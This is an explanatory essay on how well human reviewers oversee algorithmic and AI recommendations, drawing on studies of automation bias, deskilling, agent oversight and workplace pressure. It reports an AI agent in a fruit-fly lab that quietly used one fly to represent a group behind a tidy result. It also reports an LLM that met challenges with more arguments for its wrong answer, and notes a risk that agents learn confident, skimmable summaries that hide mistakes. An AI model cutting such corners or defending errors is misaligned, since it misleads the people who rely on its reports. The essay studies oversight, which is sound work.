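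In the benefits office, "no recent earnings" would be a useful explanation if the reviewer could open the wage reports with one click and see that the last one was three months old. "The claimant's overall profile suggests that she has moved abroad" would be much less useful, because the reviewer would have to work through the whole file to check it, and she could have done that without the explanation.

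More analysis does not necessarily make checking easier. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which an LLM analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to the AI's recommendation. Seeing these analyses, either one at a time or all at once, did not significantly improve people's decisions.

Explanations can also make people override recommendations more often without making their overrides more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from UT Austin's McCombs School of Business, describes a later experiment that De-Arteaga worked on. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation if its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. A recommendation can be unfair for reasons that its explanation leaves out, or correct even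 though its explanation mentions gender.

Questioning the system further may not help a reviewer who lacks other evidence. State of AI summarises a field study with more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which experts challenged an LLM's answers. The model tended to produce more arguments and comparisons to support its original answer instead of correcting it. A reviewer who mistakes these for new evidence could become more confident in a wrong answer because she questioned it.

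Explanations still have uses besides catching individual errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which written narratives greatly improved people's understanding of how a model had reasoned but did not change how often they agreed with it. That understanding could help the head of a service notice that a system relies on the wrong factors, even if it doesn't help reviewers make better decisions in individual cases.

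### An agent in a biology laboratory

An AI agent analysing data may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, and a mistake at any step can affect the answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied this problem for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks properly.

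Passi and Singh divide effective oversight of agents into four components. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its final output. *Control* means directing how it works, partly through permissions set before it starts. *Intervention* means stepping in soon enough to stop or repair a failure. They found that builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a request for approval usually takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's steps. But users who understand little about the agent and see little of what it does have no good way to decide when to pause it.

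One of the laboratory's tests used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of the correct answer, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded.

When they reviewed the steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and no one could have spotted the error from the tidy output file.

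Unlike most users, the scientists knew roughly what the answer should be, but checking the answer was still not enough. A caseworker who asks an agent to work out a claimant's average income has no correct figure to compare with the agent's answer. If the agent used one month's payslip to represent the whole year, she would have to look at the calculation to find out.

### Checking afterwards and watching live

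Reviewing an agent's steps afterwards can expose a shortcut like this, but the record may be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it, and might still not learn why the agents chose a particular tool or trusted one source over another. By then, an agent with access to files or payments could have done lasting damage.

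A user who watches the agent live may be able to stop it in time, but she has to interpret much the same information while the agent keeps working and changing its plan. Passi and Singh recommend giving her a few cues that would reveal a serious problem. One scientist in the laboratory used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not alternate, he would know something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

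The graph could not reveal every problem. One of the agent's tasks was to label when a leg was on the ground or in the air, which involved passing data between programs. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. If the agent overlooked this, every label would be off by one video frame, but the graph would still look plausible. The scientists did not watch the agents continuously, so the fieldwork shows what a useful cue looks like but not how many failures people catch by watching live.

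An agent's account of its own reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading, so a reviewer needs records that the agent did not write to justify itself.

### What to put on the screen

Passi and Singh propose that users should be able to click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. In the benefits office, clicking on "no recent earnings" should open the wage reports themselves, with the date of the latest one at the top. A link to another AI-written summary would not give the reviewer independent evidence. She also has to open the link, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

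A log tied to each result would be easier to use than a single long record. In the laboratory's test, the software could show how many flies were used to calculate the average speed, right next to that figure. A scientist who expected a whole group and saw "1" would have found the shortcut in seconds. The software should generate the count from the data, since a count written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. Passi and Singh add that the right amount of detail depends on the user. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record, while a beginner may do better with alerts and short summaries.

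Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to cases the system handles poorly. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 claimants have two part-time jobs and the system is wrong about 20 of them. With a warning on those 60 cases, the reviewer would know that a third of those recommendations are wrong, compared with one in 20 across the whole list. She could check all 60 in 12 hours. If the office put the same warning on every case, she would soon learn to ignore it.

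A system could also flag unusual-looking cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that, in the skin study, people did better than the AI when images contained atypical features or unrelated objects, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. Flagging atypical images would therefore send people the cases where they can help most.

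According to Okoone, the Harvard study suggests testing screens that give reasons for and against a recommendation, or that disclose the system's uncertainty when it passes a set threshold. Seeing reasons on both sides might make a reviewer less inclined to accept the first answer she reads. But if both sets of reasons come from the same incomplete records, neither will include the wages that an employer has not yet reported.

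Warnings have a similar gap, because an office can write them only for weaknesses it knows about or can detect. Nobody could have warned the call workers about the fault in Allegheny County before someone discovered it, but the workers could still open the original records.

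## The reviewer's judgement and skill

A reviewer can open the original records and still approve a wrong recommendation. Suppose the system in the benefits office recommends stopping a man's payment because he seems to have moved abroad, but his file contains last month's payslip from a local shop. The reviewer has time to read the payslip and does so, but she may still conclude that he must have left since then, or that the system has detected something she can't see.

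### Why people accept wrong answers

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's output as a "replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". This saves effort and usually works. If 95% of recommendations are right, a reviewer who accepts them without checking will seldom be wrong, and she may never find out when she was.

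The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. Similarly, a benefits reviewer could stop a payment because the system wrongly flagged it, or never look at a claimant the system failed to flag.

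Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. If the screen opens with the AI's answer, "moved abroad", the reviewer may read a payslip looking for a reason to discount it. Telling her to examine the file more thoroughly may not help, because she would read the rest of it the same way.

A reviewer can also reach the right answer and then abandon it because she trusts the system more than herself. This may be sensible. Suppose she is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and believes the system is right in 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the system is

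(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 86%

She therefore has good reason to defer to the system. But if the system's accuracy has fallen to 50% without her knowledge, she is right in 80% of their disagreements. Disagreements would also rise from about 22 to 50 in every 100 cases. That should alert her that something has changed, but unless she learns the correct answers, she can't tell whether the system has got worse or she has.

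### An AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still practising under supervision and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.

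In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected this second procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help people override the AI's mistakes.

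Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block of ten to 58.33% in the last. Participants who classified the sounds before seeing the AI's advice gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. So the sounds had not become harder, and the advice was making these participants' final answers worse.

Participants corrected some errors. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI alone, and in the last block they rejected 58% of its answers, all of which were wrong. But they would have done better without the AI. In the first block, when the AI was 90% accurate, they would have done better by always following it.

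Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the cognitive forcing group, which classified the sounds first, scored 52.08%, close to chance, while the other group scored 64.58%. Each group had only 24 people, and the two did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. The results are therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

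Only six participants (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes. People can evidently reject individual answers without realising that the system has failed. A reviewer who did this in the benefits office would correct a few claimants' decisions but have no reason to warn anyone about the rest.

Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so it was still neutral when every answer the AI gave was wrong. In the group that classified the sounds first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to question their own judgement instead of the system.

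Participants did one narrow task in a laboratory, with no patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. Schlicker and colleagues can't tell whether the wrong answers or the mismatched pictures had more effect in the last block. Over a third of participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. The researchers expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in a real clinic.

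### Evidence that doctors did not use

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the information they needed to discover that an AI was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

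The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Among 30 patients in the second group, this difference would mean about five fewer recoveries. The physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that the physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

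Following the labels made the drug look effective. A typical physician in the second experiment treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Of the 30 others, she treated 11 and saw about eight recover. The first group produced twice as many apparent successes, although the recovery rate was the same. To discover that the drug was useless, she needed to compare treated with untreated patients, but she had left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Similarly, a benefits office that stops every payment its system flags may never learn how many of those claimants were still eligible.

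The physicians came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They knew nothing about each patient except the label, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI, so many probably assumed it worked. The effect may not be specific to AI, since people may be slow to question any official-looking category. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among the general public without explicitly saying that an AI had produced the labels.

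### Planted errors and biased predictions

General training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

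Physicians who saw AI suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones would be about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, which may have prevented some mistakes. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the faulty suggestions made physicians do worse than they would have without AI.

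In an older and larger study of a different kind of AI, Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states in 2022 and early 2023, as The Hospitalist reported. The clinicians assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model's predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

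Explanations did not solve the problem of biased AI misleading clinicians, although some revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, though bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### When does deciding first help?

Cognitive forcing had worked better in *To Trust or to Think*. In that 2021 experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient and how often they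 followed the AI's mistakes.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did much better. Across all meals, it made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the cognitive forcing group were correct slightly less often (roughly 67%, compared with 72%), so they may have rejected some good advice too.

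*To Trust or to Think* also cites earlier research in which people made better decisions if they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The skin study described in the previous section supports this, at least for cases where the AI was wrong. However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

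*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which clinicians and the AI gave their opinions made little difference overall. The 70 US clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. The trial was too small to reliably detect a three-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. The AI was very accurate on these cases, so the trial provides little evidence about how the order affects people when the AI is wrong.

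None of these studies was meant to explain why the results differ, but their designs suggest some reasons. Someone who has to look at a plate for herself may see rice that the AI missed, and she can still point to it when the AI's answer differs from hers. A doctor who hears a faint murmur has much less to point to. Cognitive forcing makes her form her own opinion but gives her no new reason to trust it over a system she believes is 96% accurate. In the benefits office, deciding first would probably help most where a document such as the payslip can settle the question, and less where the reviewer has only an impression that a claimant is telling the truth.

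Deciding first also loses much of its value if the AI has access to the person's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who went first gave their diagnoses to the system, which was supposed to assess the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if the clinician had gone first, but only 3% of the time if the AI had. A clinician could mistake this agreement for confirmation, even though her own answer had influenced the AI. An office should save the reviewer's answer where the system cannot access it.

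*To Trust or to Think* combined three forms of cognitive forcing, only one of which matches the procedure Schlicker and colleagues used. Their experiment had 24 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Deciding first also takes longer. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians who did this correctly spent about 12 minutes on a case, compared with 10.5 minutes when the AI went first. A reviewer with 150 cases a week would need almost four extra hours. She may also resent the procedure, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

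### Skills that fade without practice

Cognitive forcing depends on the reviewer being able to form a sound view of her own. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation may erode that ability. Designers automate the work they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. But the operator no longer does the routine work that maintained her skills, and she gets less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

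This loss of skill is called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looks for it among doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. The study covers 1,443 examinations done without the tool, and compares those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

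The 19 doctors were experienced, so the decline is worrying if the AI caused it. But the study was observational and compared two periods, and the patients, the workload or something else at the centres may also have changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may have become less attentive without the tool's prompts rather than less able. The study measured how well they found growths on their own, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes.

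Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems, so her judgement weakens and she loses touch with the details of the work. This leaves her least prepared for the rare failures in which her intervention matters most. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire these skills. Even experts can rely too heavily on an agent when they work slightly outside their field, as when a programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

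Poor review could also make the agent worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as evidence that a system has done well. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward the agent for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make its mistakes harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not report having observed it.

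Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise, often while it is still working. This difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence for the wider argument comes from older kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of people writing with AI. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not follow agent users over time to see whether their skills decline.

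Even a sensible division of work can leave reviewers with less practice. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and erodes their expertise. They offer this as a perspective and did not test it. If they are right, an office that sends its reviewer only the 150 riskiest recommendations gains accuracy now but may weaken the reviewer's skill over time. New recruits may also struggle to recognise unusual claims if they never handle ordinary ones.

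### Warnings with a trial behind them

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also tested a remedy, this time with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three other AI models.

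Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or quite small. They received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. The experience of Schlicker's participants with the 96% figure gives some reason to think the traffic light did, which showed physicians where to look.

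The warnings gave the physicians a second opinion, so the improvement doesn't show that their own judgement got better. Other models may also detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors they would make themselves. An office that adopted such warnings would need to test them on its system's real mistakes.

### Practice, failure cases and feedback

Other remedies are plausible but have less evidence behind them. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, proposed introducing them to a system through test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses, but called the design of such training an open research question. Qazi's physicians had taken a course on AI in general, so the limited protection it gave them does not show that training on one system's real failures would fail too. The benefits office could give new reviewers 50 past cases, including several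 in which the system misread two part-time incomes. Reviewers would then learn where the system goes wrong, which they cannot learn from an overall accuracy figure. The office would have to update the cases whenever the system changed.

The World Economic Forum article proposes regular work without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise agents. Neither tested how much practice is enough. In the benefits office, the reviewer might decide 15 cases a week without seeing the system's recommendations. If they all came from the morning list, she could be right in about 95% of cases by always answering "stop". The office should therefore mix in claimants the system did not flag.

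Rotation could provide this practice as part of normal work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between doing the same task with and without AI, which might preserve skills and relieve fatigue. Moving a reviewer to an unrelated job would give her a rest but no practice in judging claims. Schlicker and colleagues say that making people assess every case before they see the AI's answer may also help preserve their skills, though it did not improve accuracy in the experiment. If so, an office might have reason to keep cognitive forcing, but these trials did not measure its long-term effect.

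When the reviewer and the system disagree, her main difficulty is that she doesn't know which of them is usually right. Feedback on the errors she missed would help with this. The office could recheck a random sample of her decisions and return any mistakes with the document that should have changed her mind. If it also recorded her answer before she saw the recommendation, it could tell her how often she had given up a correct view. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, rotation or retraining.

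The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues received feedback after every patient but did not learn that the labels were wrong. They saw one result at a time, and their own choices affected which results they saw. A reviewer might learn more from a monthly comparison showing, for instance, that the system was wrong far more often about people with two part-time jobs than about other claimants. Whether this would improve her decisions is also untested.

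Schlicker and colleagues argue that detecting a failing system should not be left to individual doctors, because hospitals and developers can monitor results across many patients and are under less pressure than someone treating one of them. Similarly, the head of the benefits service could notice that the system's recommendations had doubled in a month, or shifted towards one group of claimants, when each reviewer saw only a slightly odd list.

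## Freedom to disagree inside the organisation

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office reads the payslip and correctly concludes that the man still lives in the country. She has a working override button, and the office's rules appear to leave her free to refuse the recommendation to stop his payment. She may still approve it because her employer has made it harder for her to disagree than to agree. An override might count against her at her next appraisal, or need a signature from a manager who dislikes being asked.

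### A target for staying close to the algorithm

NaviHealth manages the care of older Americans on private Medicare plans after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million earlier ones. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow the patient's progress and can press for a longer stay.

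Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, in a series reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. According to internal documents, naviHealth's 2022 goal for coordinators was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days its algorithm predicted. For 2023 the goal was less than 1%. The goal applied to the combined total for a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days for ten patients, their stays were supposed to total less than 101. Former employees said they could be disciplined for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet her goals, which included this target and deadlines for paperwork.

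Even a coordinator who judged every case correctly could miss such a target. Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm predicts 17 days for each patient and is right on average, but the days patients need vary with a standard deviation of six days. By chance alone, the average stay would exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time for a group of ten patients and about 31% of the time for a group of 300. The coordinator could be sure of meeting the target only by shortening some stays.

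A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, where such chance differences would largely cancel out. According to the spokesperson, the company used the target as one of several measures and did not apply it to the care of individual patients, and supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if coordinators missed it. But one of the documents STAT reviewed listed the target among a single coordinator's goals for the year.

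### What UnitedHealth says, and what the court wants to see

UnitedHealth denies using the nH Predict algorithm to refuse care. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers say that coordinators may approve care but only physicians, whom the company calls medical directors, may deny it. They say that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the algorithm, and that coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient but set the schedule using their clinical judgement.

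This explains who makes the final decision, but the target affects the coordinator's earlier one. If she thinks a patient needs another week, she can approve it, which adds seven days to her total, or refer the case to a physician, who may end the payments. The target gives her a reason to refer it. So even if the physicians never look at the prediction, it can influence which cases reach them and whether the coordinator argues for a longer stay.

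A coordinator's arguments may also go unread. In 2021, coordinators complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages seen by STAT. A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

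Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of their claims but let two contract claims proceed, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The insurer had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the case depends on whether it kept that promise.

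The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but the court disagreed. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. NaviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the rise alone doesn't show what effect the targets had, though the documents might.

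The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

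### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

An organisation can discourage disagreement without setting any target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration officials should consider doing next, such as deporting someone or changing their immigration bail conditions. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool and reported that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. Lawyers quoted by the group said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations in their clients' cases without giving reasons.

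The Home Office replied that a member of staff considers every recommendation and can accept or reject it. In a statement quoted by the ICO, it said there were "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. Home Office officials therefore do not face the kind of pressure that naviHealth's coordinators described. But when they are unsure about a case, accepting the recommendation takes less work than rejecting it.

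It is sensible to ask people to explain why they reject a tool's recommendations, because those who maintain the tool can learn from the explanations where it goes wrong. They learn little from "I agreed". But unexplained acceptances leave the record incomplete. If an official accepts a recommendation to deport someone and writes nothing, a manager can't later tell whether the official weighed the evidence or just clicked.

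Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about two tools, IPIC and one that concerns electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Its legal submission runs to 94 pages, according to Computer Weekly.

### Asking a doctor first

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does. The Wall Street Journal reported in *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She followed the protocol and drew blood, which carried a small risk of infecting the patient,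 though he did not have sepsis.

The same article described a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in a patient's interest. Of those, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the nurses described their own experience, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is across US hospitals.

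A hospital has good reason to be careful, since sepsis can quickly kill a patient whose nurse dismisses a correct alert. But under this rule, the nurse can follow the alert alone, while to dismiss it she has to find a doctor, interrupt him and persuade him to share the responsibility. If he is busy, she may draw the blood simply because it is quicker.

Needing permission does not always stop people from disagreeing. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a report that the screening tool had labelled mandatory, yet they left about a third of those reports uninvestigated. How much the requirement deters staff probably depends on how easily they can reach the supervisor and how often she says yes. A benefits office could make the delay less harmful by continuing a claimant's payments while the reviewer waits for her manager's answer.

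### Who takes the blame

Clerks in Poland's job centres had neither a target nor a doctor to consult, but they overrode fewer than 1 in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch reported that they lacked time and feared questions from supervisors. These problems reinforce each other, because a clerk with a few minutes per person can't gather the evidence she would need to defend her decision if someone challenged it. If she leaves the score alone, she can say that the computer produced it. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a proper basis in legislation for the data it used. The job centres therefore never tested whether clerks with more time and better protection would have made better use of their right to override.

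Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how such people, as the humans nearest to a failure, can take the blame for it and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the automated systems had given them confusing information.

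After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash, so she did have some control. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Someone in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake and still take more of the blame than their control over the system justifies.

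Blame can affect a reviewer's decisions long before anything goes wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a chance p that a recommendation is wrong. If she overrides a correct recommendation, she suffers blame B. If she accepts a wrong one, she suffers blame rB, so r is 1 if the office treats both mistakes equally. The paperwork for an override costs her cB. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

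cB + (1 − p)B < p × rB

or, put more simply, when p is greater than (1 + c)/(1 + r). The table shows how sure she has to be.

| Blame for a wrong acceptance, compared with a wrong override | No paperwork | Paperwork costs a tenth as much as the blame for a wrong override |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never overrides | Never overrides |
| A quarter | More than 80% | More than 88% |
| Half | More than 67% | More than 73% |
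| Equal | More than 50% | More than 55% |
| Three times as much | More than 25% | More than 27.5% |

If the office blames her only for failed overrides, she gains nothing by overriding, even when she is certain that the system is wrong. Blaming her equally for wrong approvals is much better but may still not lead to the decisions the office wants. If wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the office should want her to refuse any recommendation to stop that has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Under equal blame, she would still approve recommendations with a 25% to 50% chance of being wrong.

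Most reviewers also care about the people affected, so the calculation describes the pressure on a reviewer but doesn't predict what she will do. Former coordinators at naviHealth said the target often forced them to choose between their job performance and their conscience, and some kept asking for longer stays.

The law can add to this pressure. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. If an AI had advised the standard treatment, they judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had advised an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. The experiment did not test how doctors behave, but a doctor who knew of the results would have another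 reason to follow advice that matches standard care.

### The case for limiting discretion

Managers who discourage overrides may be right to doubt their staff's judgement. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the companies began using the test. The more often hiring managers overrode its recommendations, the sooner their new employees tended to leave, which suggests that many overrides reflected mistakes or personal preferences rather than useful knowledge about the applicants.

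Overrides can also be unfair. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where a law recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, so greater freedom to override would not have helped the Black defendants.

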